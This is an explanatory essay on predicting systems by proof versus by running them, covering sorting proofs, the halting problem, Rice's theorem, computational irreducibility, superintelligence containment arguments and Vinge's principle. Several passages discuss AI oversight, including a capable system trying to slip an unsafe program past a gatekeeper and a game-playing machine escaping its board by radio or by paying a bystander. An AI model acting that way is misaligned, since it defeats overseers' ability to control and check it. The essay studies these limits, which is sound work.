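# Predicting a system from its known properties versus running it

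## What are the two ways to predict what a system will do?

You can find out what a computer program will do either by running it and watching, or by reasoning from something already known about it, such as a proof, a description of what it is for, or its record so far. Software engineers call these two methods testing and verification. The same choice exists for clocks, people and AI agents (programs that pursue a goal by taking actions).

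### One small program

*Insertion Sort*, a chapter of Software Foundations, an online textbook on computer-checked proof, contains a program of a few lines that sorts a list of whole numbers in ascending order. The program sets the first number aside, sorts the rest of the list by the same method, and then inserts the first number just ahead of the first entry that is at least as large. On the input 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5, the output is 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 9. Running, or executing, a program means carrying out its steps on a particular input and observing the result. Running this program on this list gives the whole answer and, with a little extra effort, a log of every comparison, but no guarantee about the result for another list.

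The chapter also defines a correct sorting program. For every list, the output must be in order and must be a permutation of the input, meaning it has the same items, each occurring as often as before. A precise statement of what a system is supposed to do is called a specification. Both conditions are needed, because a program that always returned the empty list would satisfy the first. The textbook leaves the proof that insertion sort meets the specification as an exercise for the student. Once that is proved, "always returns a sorted permutation" is a known property of the program. A property is a statement about a system's behaviour over a whole range of inputs, here all lists of whole numbers, most of which the program will never be run on.

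The proof doesn't cover how much time or memory the program uses, which the chapter works out for only one example. Very different programs can also share the proven property. *A bargain for mergesorts* (Cohen and Sakaguchi, 2024) proves the same correctness results for a whole family of programs that sort by merging short sorted lists into longer ones. Two of these programs merge the same ten numbers in different groupings and produce the same list. Some of the programs, but not all, run out of stack memory and crash on long inputs, at least in programming languages that compute a function's arguments in full before calling it. Someone who knew only the correctness theorem could not tell which program was running.

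TimSort, the sorting routine that Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002 and that Java later adopted, shows that one expected property of a program can hold while another fails. Peters said at its release that sorting n items would take time proportional to at most n log n. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (Auger, Jugé and colleagues, 2018) reports that nobody proved this until more than ten years after major languages had adopted the routine. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, tried to prove that the Java version sorts correctly and found that it could crash. The routine keeps a table of the sorted stretches it has yet to merge, with room for 40 entries, but a specially constructed array of 67,108,864 items needs 41. An earlier crash report had already led to one repair, and the bug database listed the problem as fixed.

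De Gouw's group repaired the routine and proved by machine that the new version always finishes without an error of this kind. They did not prove that it sorts, so for a while its freedom from such crashes was better established than its ability to sort. Java's developers instead kept the old code and enlarged the table, but Auger and colleagues later found a mistake in that correction too.

### Full detail on one input, partial information on all

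Running a program shows everything observable about its behavior on one input, while a known property gives one fact that holds for every input it covers. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra knew of exceptions. If a program has finitely many possible inputs, someone can try them all, though this may take too long to be practical. There are 2^54 ways to multiply two 27-bit numbers, and at 2^14 multiplications a second, checking them all would take nearly 35,000 years. A programmer can also combine the two methods by proving that the program handles all inputs of a certain class alike, then running it on one of them.

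The essay also argues for testing. One failing run shows that a bug exists, whereas a failed proof attempt may only mean that the proof software missed something. In the essay's example, the software warned of an error that could occur only if a certain list was empty, which it never could be. A little testing may therefore find a real bug, while half a proof is often useless. That seems right for ordinary bugs, but the forty-first table entry is not an ordinary bug, and people found it by attempting a proof.

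Partial information about a system can still determine its output completely. *Init.Data.List.Perm*, a library file in the proof-checking language Lean, contains a theorem that two sorted lists must be equal if they are permutations of each other. The theorem requires an ordering in which only identical items tie, as with numbers. Under that condition, each input has only one output that meets the sorting specification. Anyone who knows that a program meets the specification can therefore predict its exact output without reading its code, though they still have to work it out by sorting the list some other way.

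When items can tie, the specification allows more than one output. A staff list sorted by surname may contain two Smiths, and either can come first. Cohen and Sakaguchi therefore also prove stability, which means that tied items keep their input order. This makes the output unique again. A specification may allow one output or thousands, depending on how much it requires.

Someone who relies on a property of a system needs grounds for believing that the system has it. A certificate is evidence that is easier to check than to produce, and a formal proof is the strongest kind. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses the term for evidence that a single answer is correct. Its first example is a program that decides whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that every link joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program returns only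 yes or no, while a certifying program also returns a certificate. The certificate for a yes is the colouring itself, and the certificate for a no is a closed loop with an odd number of links, around which the two colours cannot alternate. The user can check either one directly, without trusting or even understanding the program.

In the talk *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn observes that a single pass over a sorting program's output is enough to check that it is in order. Checking that no item has gone missing is as hard as sorting, but it is usually trivial to prove in advance that none will, for instance when the program only ever swaps items. The good evidence that takes the least work therefore combines a proof that no items are lost with a check that the actual output is in order.

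### A known machine with an unknown output

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, but someone who has the program's full text and its input can still be uncertain about the output. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) illustrate this with a box in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The box has one chute at the top and two at the bottom. It contains a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated contraption in which, for example, a ball tips a lever that releases a weight that pulls a string. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of the two lower chutes.

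An observer may be unsure where the ball will come out because they don't know which machine is in the box. Standard probability theory handles this case well by having the observer spread their belief over the possible machines. But the theory also assumes that reasoners are logically omniscient, meaning that they know every consequence of what they believe, so an observer who knew the machine would also know the chute. Real reasoners are bounded, which means they have limited time and memory and cannot work out everything that follows from what they know. A bounded reasoner may have the machine's complete blueprint and still not know which chute the ball will come out of.

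That condition is logical uncertainty, which means not knowing the result of a computation even though its definition is fully known. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Card players have both logical uncertainty and ignorance about the world, such as not knowing an opponent's cards. Their uncertainty is logical when they know the rules and every card on the table but haven't worked out which hands these allow, and more facts about the cards would not resolve it.

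The owner of the blueprint has the same two options as the owner of the sorting program. They can drop a ball in, or they can look for a property that settles the outcome without tracing the whole path. For example, every route to the left chute might pass through a gate that has been welded shut. If neither option is practical, they have to guess. There are methods for guessing well, including the algorithm in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which assigns probabilities to the outputs of long computations. Such a method has to give sensible probabilities early, because, as *Inductive Coherence* (2016) notes, doing so only after running the computation defeats the purpose.

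### Kinds of knowledge and kinds of running

Few systems come with a proof, so most predictions rest on weaker knowledge. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished ways of predicting a thing by what the predictor assumes about it. *The Intentional Stance*, a Lancaster University teaching page on Dennett, gives the example of a clockwork clock. One could apply physics to its springs and wheels and work out that it will show five o'clock in fifteen minutes. Or one could rely on the fact that somebody designed it to keep time, without examining the wheels. Predicting a chess computer's moves from physics is possible in principle, but the calculation would be enormous and would amount to retracing what the machine does. Dennett's other options are to rely on the program's design, or to assume that the computer wants to win and work out what a sensible player would do.

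With proof at the top, the sources of known properties run roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

- A proof covers every input within its scope, provided its assumptions hold.
- A specification without a proof supports a prediction only as far as the builders succeeded in meeting it. TimSort's n log n had this status for over a decade.
- Design knowledge, meaning an understanding of what the parts are for and how they fit together, works until something breaks or the design contains a flaw that nobody has noticed.
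- Known goals let an opponent expect a strong chess program to take an undefended queen, without having read a line of its code. They give less help in choosing between two good moves, and none if the opponent has the goals wrong.
- A record of accuracy is the share of past cases, drawn from a stated distribution, in which the system's answer was right. It makes the next answer more or less credible and gives no reason why that answer should be right.

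The order is not strict. A long record on the right kind of case can be worth more than a careless specification.

The most direct way to predict a system by running it is to run the system itself where it will work, in which case the prediction and the event are the same thing. Simulating a system means running a copy or model of it, usually in a modelled environment, to predict what the original will do. An exact copy of a deterministic program will match the original on the same input, but a model matches only in the respects its builder thought to include. Soares and Fallenstein recall a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an automated search by trial and selection to try to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The search produced a circuit that used the tracks on the board as a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby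 computers. A simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would have had no radio waves, so the search could not have found this solution there.

Sampling means running a system on many random inputs and averaging the results. It estimates typical behaviour well but rare behaviour poorly. If a program fails on one input in a million, a thousand random runs have about a one in a thousand chance of including a failure.

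### When running is already acting

For a sorting routine, all this is a matter of convenience, since a run uses little electricity and the owner can throw the output away. Running an agent that acts can do harm. Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI agent with access to its bank account will pay a fraudulent invoice. If the company runs the agent on the real invoice with the real account and the agent pays, the company learns this only after the money has gone. The overseer (the person, institution or program responsible for deciding whether an AI system may act) needed to know beforehand. Testing a copy with a pretend account avoids the loss, but the overseer then has to know that the copy's surroundings resemble the real ones in every way that affects the agent. A simulation of Bird and Layzell's circuit would have failed to meet this condition.

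An agent has the same difficulty when it predicts the results of its own actions. Soares and Fallenstein consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. It will take exactly one action, but to choose well it must compare that action with others it will never take. Because it can't observe the results of those other actions, it has to reason about them. They add that an agent reasons under logical uncertainty whenever it considers the consequences of a plan or the effects of running a piece of software.

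They conclude that extensive testing and a feeling that a highly capable system will go on working are not enough where mistakes could be catastrophic. They want an exact account of the problem the system is meant to solve and of why this particular system should be expected to solve it, though they concede that the second part must wait until such systems exist. They argue that the stakes demand this account, but they do not show that anyone can supply it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that a working predictive theory of bounded reasoners would remove the need to run any machine-learning experiment whose outcome the theory already predicted. If the experiment were dangerous, avoiding that danger would matter far more than saving computing time.

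## When is there no shortcut to running the program?

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no theory can predict what every program will do, so no theory can replace running programs in every case. His argument takes only a few lines, and the proofs of several later limits on prediction reuse its main idea.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem asks for a single method that takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always answers correctly whether the program will eventually stop on that input. Suppose someone has written such a method as a program called H. Programs are text, so one program can take another's text as its input, or even its own. That makes it possible to write a further program, G, which works like this:

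1. G receives the text of some program p.
2. G runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
3. If H's answer is "halts", G goes into an endless loop. If H's answer is "runs forever", G stops.

When G is run on its own text, it loops forever if H predicts that it will halt and stops if H predicts that it will run forever, so H is wrong either way. This is true however H works, so no such program exists. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable when no algorithm always finishes with the correct answer.

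Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, where each square records whether that program halts on that text. The diagonal squares record whether each program halts on its own text. G does the opposite of what each diagonal square records, so its row would differ from every row in the table. But G is a program, so a complete table would have to include it.

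If a program halts, running it for long enough will show this, but no amount of running can show that a program never halts. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a gatekeeper who must decide whether a program may run, with opening a safe standing for a forbidden action. The program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. It is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Pérez-Acle ran it on every even number up to 2,000,004 and the safe stayed shut. This is weak evidence, since mathematicians already knew of no exception below 4 × 10^18. To be certain, the gatekeeper would have to settle the conjecture.

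### From halting to other behaviour

Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1951 that the same limit applies to nearly every question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, and behavioural if it depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written. "Never opens the safe" is such a property. The theorem doesn't cover "is under a hundred lines long", which depends on how the program is written and can be checked by counting lines.

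The theorem follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. Suppose a silent program, which runs forever without doing anything visible, lacks a given non-trivial behavioural property. Because the property is non-trivial, some other program q has it. To find out whether a machine M halts on an input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w without showing any of its work and then behaves exactly like q. The new program has the property if M halts on w, and otherwise it stays silent forever and lacks the property. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program has the property would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it and the answers swapped.

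A gatekeeper might instead certify only some safe programs, as long as it never certifies an unsafe one. Pérez-Acle shows how to write a safe program that any such gatekeeper will fail to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. Such a certificate would make the program unsafe, so a gatekeeper that makes no mistakes can never accept one. The search therefore goes on forever and the safe stays shut. Anyone who trusts the gatekeeper can see that the program is harmless, although the gatekeeper can never certify it. The program isn't especially long either, since Pérez-Acle's versions for four simple gatekeepers were each under a thousand characters longer than the gatekeeper's own text.

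### Prediction against a deadline

A deadline makes these questions decidable, because we can run the program for T steps in a sealed environment and see whether it opens the safe in that time. Ideally, we could predict the answer by reading the program, in much less time than running it would take.

A diagonal argument shows that no shortcut works for every program. Suppose a predictor D always correctly predicts whether a program will open a safe within T steps. We can write a program that runs D on the program's own text with the limit T, then opens the safe if D predicts it won't and does nothing if D predicts it will. If D finishes early enough for the program to open the safe within T steps, D's prediction is wrong. D must therefore take roughly T steps to be right. The figure is rough because running one program inside another slows it by a constant factor on a standard model of an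 ordinary computer.

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, establishes that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. For example, a computer can solve some problems in about n² steps but not in about n, where n is the length of the input. Predicting what arbitrary programs do within a time limit is a problem of this kind, so a predictor that always takes less time than running the program must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer.

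Pérez-Acle built these contrary programs for eight gatekeepers and tested each at eight time limits, from 8 steps to 1,024. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the full limit was always right. The other seven were always wrong, including one that ran the program for half the limit. The contrary program built for that one waited for its verdict and opened the safe two steps later.

Real computers have finite memory, which limits how long a program must run before we know whether it will ever open the safe, but the limit is usually too large to help. A machine with m bits of memory has only 2^m possible states, so a program that has not opened the safe after 2^m steps has repeated a state and will never open it. With just 300 bits of memory, 2^m is already more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

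Ordinary programs are much easier to predict than these contrary ones. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% opened the safe. Among the longest, with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs. A 128-step test caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. Pérez-Acle calls the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical", but warns that random programs are little guide to the ones AI agents write. The result might somewhat reassure an overseer if a program's author is merely careless, but much less if the author is a capable system trying to get an unsafe program past the gatekeeper.

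### Announced predictions

A related problem, which needs no theory of computation, arises when a system can read a forecast of its own behavior and act against it. For example, a box with a red lamp and a green lamp might read a card forecasting which lamp it will light, then light the other one. Anyone who knows what is on the card can predict the box, but no one can write a correct forecast on the card, because the box will make either choice false. More computing power doesn't help. The predictor can seal the forecast in an envelope that the box can't read, or write "red if the card says green, and green if it says red", which is true but doesn't identify which lamp will light.

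Keeping a forecast secret does not always help, because the target may be able to work it out by running the predictor's code, as the contrary programs above did. A predictor facing such a target has to hide its method as well as its answer, or use a method that takes more computation than the target can do. The problem arises only when the target is designed to do the opposite of the forecast. A program that ignores the forecast doesn't cause it, and even two agents that predict each other need not get stuck if neither is trying to do the opposite of what the other predicts.

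### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems are hard to predict even though they aren't designed to do the opposite of what is predicted. He calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no way to find its state after, say, a million steps with much less work than running all of them. The standard examples are cellular automata, in which every cell in a row or grid repeatedly changes its value according to its neighbours' values.

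In the automaton Rule 110, each cell is 0 or 1. At each step, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if the cells on both sides are 1 (Cook, 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). The row 00010 turns into 00110, then 01110, then 11010. Cook had earlier proved that this rule can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, given a starting row that encodes the machine and its data. Some questions about what Rule 110 will ever do are therefore undecidable.

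Finding the value of one cell of Rule 110 after a fixed number of steps is decidable, since one can run the automaton and look. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) recounts Turlough Neary and Damien Woods's proof that this problem is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is P-complete if it belongs to P and every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. If many processors working in parallel could predict Rule 110 drastically faster than running the steps in order, they could speed up every problem in P in the same way. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible.

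*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) draws the stronger conclusion that finding a cell's value requires simulating every step in sequence. P-completeness does not prove this. The 2009 paper describes P-complete automata that take n² steps, or n³ or more, to imitate n steps of a Turing machine. Anyone who recognised the Turing machine being imitated could run it directly and skip most of the automaton's steps.

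### When a missing shortcut turns up

Even after a long search has failed to find a shortcut, the belief that none exists can turn out to be false. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. After decades of small improvements, computer scientists adopted the hypotheses that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and used them to argue that many other problems were hard too.

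In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm, the two authors simplified and strengthened it, and Claude checked the main results in Lean. Earlier researchers had shown how to translate both problems into one about finding triangles in sparse networks, and had taken this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Because of these translations, a faster method for a lopsided version of the triangle problem also made 3SUM and shortest paths faster to solve.

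The practical gain is tiny. Leaving constant factors aside, the new exponent saves less than 2% of the work on a list of a billion numbers, and halving the work would require a list of about 10^376 numbers. But the result refutes the claim that no better exponent exists. The time hierarchy theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem cannot be refuted this way, because they have been proved. The doubt about predicting Rule 110 with many processors is a conjecture, as the 3SUM hypothesis was. So is the assumption that no algorithm for CNF-SAT, a basic problem in logic, can do substantially better than trying every combination. Alman and Vassilevska Williams did not refute that assumption.

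### Coarse questions about irreducible systems

People predicting a system seldom need every detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a simpler automaton could predict a less detailed version of a complicated one. They studied the 256 elementary rules, which include Rule 110. Under these rules, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two immediate neighbours.

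Their procedure, called coarse-graining, groups every N neighbouring cells into a block and replaces each block with a single cell whose value summarises it. One step of the coarse automaton stands for N steps of the original. A summary is valid only if, for every starting row, running the original for N steps and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and then running the coarse rule for one step. When this holds, someone who needs only the summary never has to run the original.

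Israeli and Goldenfeld found valid summaries for 240 of the 256 rules. One of these is Rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. They grouped its cells in threes and gave each group the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The coarse version is Rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. An unbroken stretch of 1s therefore loses a cell at each end on every step. Dividing 100 by 2 shows that a stretch of 100 coarse cells will be gone after 50 coarse steps, or 150 steps of Rule 146.

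But nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible, so it may have been the wrong kind of example. There is such a proof for Rule 110, but its predictable summary contained almost no information. The pattern 01010 can occur in the starting row but can never arise later, so the coarse automaton correctly predicts that it won't be seen again. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that this case is trivial and offer a better one. Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik had designed an automaton with 14 cell values that can imitate every other cellular automaton. When its cells are grouped in pairs and each pair is summarised with one of four values, the result is an automaton whose cells never change. The summary tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the complicated activity around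 them. However, Albert and Culik had left parts of their rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld chose to leave cells unchanged in those cases, which presumably helped make the summary predictable.

So a system can be irreducible in detail and still have features that take little computation to predict. But Israeli and Goldenfeld could accept any summary that worked. They note that the system determines which summaries are valid, and the observer can only choose among those. An overseer usually starts with a particular question, such as whether a program will ever send money to a stranger, and may find that no valid summary answers it.

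### Do the theorems rule out safe AI?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that nobody can contain an AI far more intelligent than people (*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, 2016; journal version 2021). They define containment as a control strategy that stops a program from acting when its action would harm humans and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs an algorithm, Harm, that takes any program and input and decides whether running the program on that input will harm anyone. They describe a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine in isolation and carries out a harmful action if the machine ever halts. This program does harm exactly if the machine halts, so Harm can't exist, because it would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

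To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate any Turing machine, that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one harmful action available. The proof about Harm is sound, but the conclusion about containment depends heavily on how containment is defined. A strategy that blocks every harmful action and a few harmless ones does not count as containment, though most people would be happy with it. The ability to simulate any machine also does not make a system dangerous, since an interpreter with no connection to the outside world can run any program, including harmful ones, without hurting anybody.

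For a single AI that carries out whatever program it receives, without restriction, no algorithm can sort all possible inputs into harmful and harmless. That is a good reason not to build such an AI, but it doesn't show that every superintelligence must work this way. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for narrow classes of programs and inputs. They think problems such as epidemics and climate change rule out such limits. They may be right about what people will want from a superintelligence, but that judgement about usefulness doesn't follow from computability theory.

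*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) similarly uses Rice's theorem to show that no general procedure can decide which agents will always meet a standard of conduct. Jilk describes an agent by its policy, which selects each action based on everything the agent has perceived and done so far. A standard of conduct is a set of acceptable histories, and every acceptable history must leave the agent at least one acceptable next action. An agent is "Good" if it always picks such an action. Jilk adds that the result "does not rule out manual proof" about a particular agent, and that an agent that never acts is easily shown to conform.

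These theorems rule out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but they don't rule out a proof about a particular program. For example, no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 machines with only five working states that nobody had yet proved to run forever. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the last of the five-state machines with a computer-checked proof, and some of the machines needed their own arguments. The general theorem allowed for this success but didn't guarantee it.

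*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo et al., 2024) concludes that developers should design systems so that their properties can be proven, rather than build arbitrary systems and try to check them afterwards. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts. Its input also has a fixed length, so trying every input would settle whether it has a given property, although this is infeasible in practice. An agent that calls the network in a loop might never stop, but a limit on the number of steps can force it to. Developers can also start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties.

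Melo and colleagues' most practical suggestion is a filter. A separate program, the judge, examines each output before release and substitutes a harmless one if the output is unacceptable. Jilk had proposed much the same device because developers would not have to prove it correct again whenever the agent learned something or they changed the agent's code. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues admit that defining one is the main difficulty. Jilk also points out that a rule about actions does not guarantee their consequences. A judge can easily enforce "never send a payment above $1,000", but to enforce "never do anything that ends in harm" it would have to predict how the world would respond to each action.

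In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that finite, halting systems are not enough, but accepts that a fixed system can be verified at one moment, at least in principle. A general AI, however, might rewrite itself, and no algorithm can decide, for all self-modifying systems, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita therefore infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

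The inference from all systems to each one fails. For example, a program could replace itself every day with a version that prints the next whole number. Its behaviour would never stop changing, but a one-line proof shows that it would never print a negative number. Gumbau Mezquita would presumably call this program too narrow to count. But then the obstacle is the system's generality rather than its changing behaviour, and Rice's theorem does not show that a general system has no provable safety property.

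## How can you foresee the result of a smarter agent's actions without foreseeing the actions?

Someone who knows what an agent wants, and how good it is at getting it, can often predict the result of its actions even if they can't predict the actions. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the website Read the Sequences. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. At each junction you can't tell which way the car will go, but you are confident that it will reach the airport. You would be just as confident if your friend lived on the other side of the city and every turn were different.

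Predictions usually cover the steps as well as the result. If a coin starts heads up and somebody turns it over once a minute, you can work out that it will show heads after 100 minutes, and you can use the same rule to work out what it will show after 37. The reasoning about the airport gives only the destination. It depends on your friend wanting you to catch the flight, knowing the city and being able to plan a route, and you can believe all of that without knowing any of the streets.

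### Vinge's principle

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge never wrote the story he thought most important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, an editor's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, named a principle after him. According to its article *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play.

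The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. If you could always predict where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. Anyone who builds a program that plays better than they do therefore cannot always predict its moves. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky adds that exact prediction is even harder than playing equally well, because the predictor would also have to foresee the opponent's mistakes.

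The Arbital article limits the claim to prediction without a machine's help. A person could get Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program with pencil and paper, as one reader objected, but that would be running the program very slowly. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, recalled in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that it examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. A person checking one position a second would need three to six years to reproduce one second of its work. So the principle limits what a weaker predictor can work out by reasoning, but does not rule out running the agent or a copy.

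Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would try to win. The stronger they believed it to be, the surer they could be of the result and the less sure of its next move. An agent that has to approve the design of a more capable successor is in the same position. Predicting who will win also requires knowing how strong the two sides are, and Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, underestimated the machine. He was confident that the 1997 version was much better than the one Kasparov had beaten the year before, but he still thought a draw was the most likely outcome, even going into the last game.

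### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves you write down a probability for every legal move. Even a weak player can make these forecasts well calibrated, so that moves given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. If there are 37 legal moves, giving each a 1 in 37 chance is well calibrated but useless. Most people can do a little better. Yudkowsky, who reported playing about two games a year, could guess that Kasparov was more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the pawn in front of the king's knight, and that he would not make a move that allowed checkmate on the next turn.

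Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* then introduces an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities you assigned to Deep Blue's moves. (Yudkowsky's original version used forecasts of Kasparov.) If you think there is a 20% chance that Deep Blue will move its knight, there is a 20% chance that RandomBlue will. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents in every position, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. RandomBlue is a worse player than you are, because you always play the best move you can see and RandomBlue plays that move only some of the time.

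Suppose that on every turn you assign a total probability of 5% to moves that look like blunders, in case Deep Blue has seen something you haven't. Over 40 turns, RandomBlue has an 87% chance of playing at least one of these moves, and it will usually be a real blunder. You also expect about two such moves from Deep Blue, but you expect them to work out in its favor.

Only a bounded reasoner can hold both pairs of forecasts. Write m₁, m₂ and so on for the opponent's moves, and h₁, h₂ and so on for everything played before each of them. If you play by a fixed method, the probability of a whole game is

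P(game) = P(m₁ | h₁) × P(m₂ | h₂) × … × P(mₙ | hₙ).

The probability of a particular game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and the probability that the opponent wins is the sum of the probabilities of all the games it wins. The move forecasts for every possible position therefore determine the forecast of the result. A reasoner with unlimited computing power who gave two opponents the same move probabilities in every position would have to expect the same result against both.

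You can't do that sum because there are far too many possible games, so you forecast the result from Deep Blue's record and from knowing that it searches for winning moves. If you could do the sum, you would find that your move probabilities implied a much weaker opponent than Deep Blue. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would correct those probabilities, because it could work out which of the odd-looking moves lose and would stop expecting Deep Blue to play them. The mismatch is a case of logical uncertainty, like that of the person who has the machine's blueprint but can't tell which chute the ball will come out of.

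Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* were unconvinced. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though gravity isn't intelligent. Another reader answered that in a simple pinball machine, the probabilities of the separate bounces are enough to prove that the ball reaches the bottom. But your probabilities for Kasparov's separate moves can't show that he will beat you at chess unless you also know that he is trying to.

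A thermostat is a better comparison. If somebody sets one to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The heating comes on whenever the room needs it to reach 20°C, just as your friend makes whichever turn leads to the airport. To predict a result without the steps, you need only a system that adjusts its actions to reach that result. The system doesn't have to be very intelligent, though its intelligence determines how many obstacles it can get around.

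### What an unexpected move tells you

If RandomBlue plays a move to which you gave a 1% chance, it has probably drawn a move that you were right to think was bad, and you can expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue plays the same move, it has calculated that the move gives it a better chance of winning than any other, including the one you thought best. You then have reason to conclude that the move is better than you thought, and to expect to lose sooner.

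The Future of Life Institute has published the same advice about AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. Human professionals thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. If you prefer one move and AlphaGo plays another, the advice is to change your opinion of the two moves rather than of AlphaGo. The advice holds even if AlphaGo sometimes plays imperfectly, as long as people can't tell when.

Foreseeing the result requires the program to work properly. In the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue made a strange move. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) cites a book by Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's programmers, who says outside analysts could not agree whether the move was weak or obliquely strategic. The programmers eventually found that a bug had stopped the computer from playing the move it had calculated to be best. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from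 Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports that it made a random move instead.

For one turn, then, Kasparov was playing something like RandomBlue, but he drew the conclusion that would have been right for Deep Blue. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston quotes the writer Nate Silver as saying that Kasparov took the move for "a sign of superior intelligence". Kasparov won that game, but Deep Blue won two of the other five and drew three. Nobody can say how much the episode affected his play. ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* identifies the move as the 44th and leaves readers to judge Silver's quip that it was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good". To know which conclusion to draw, Kasparov would have needed evidence beyond the move itself about whether the program was working.

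### Games simple enough to solve

Vinge's principle fails where the weaker agent can also play perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw against any opponent and can work out the best replies as well as a superintelligence could. If several moves are equally good, you may not know which one the superintelligence will choose, but that isn't because it is smarter than you.

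Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* warns that every game takes place inside a much more complicated world. If the tic-tac-toe machine can use its transistors as a radio transmitter and pay a bystander to punch you, its options aren't limited to moves on the board. Bird and Layzell's circuit showed that the radio is less far-fetched than it sounds. The article also describes cases where people couldn't recognise a winning plan even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the eleventh century could understand cooling a house with river water, but would not see from a sketch of an air conditioner that it would work.

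Being unable to predict a system is not, by itself, evidence that it is smarter than you. A program that searches among options people seldom consider may constantly surprise them and still be less competent than they are.

### Dennett's three stances

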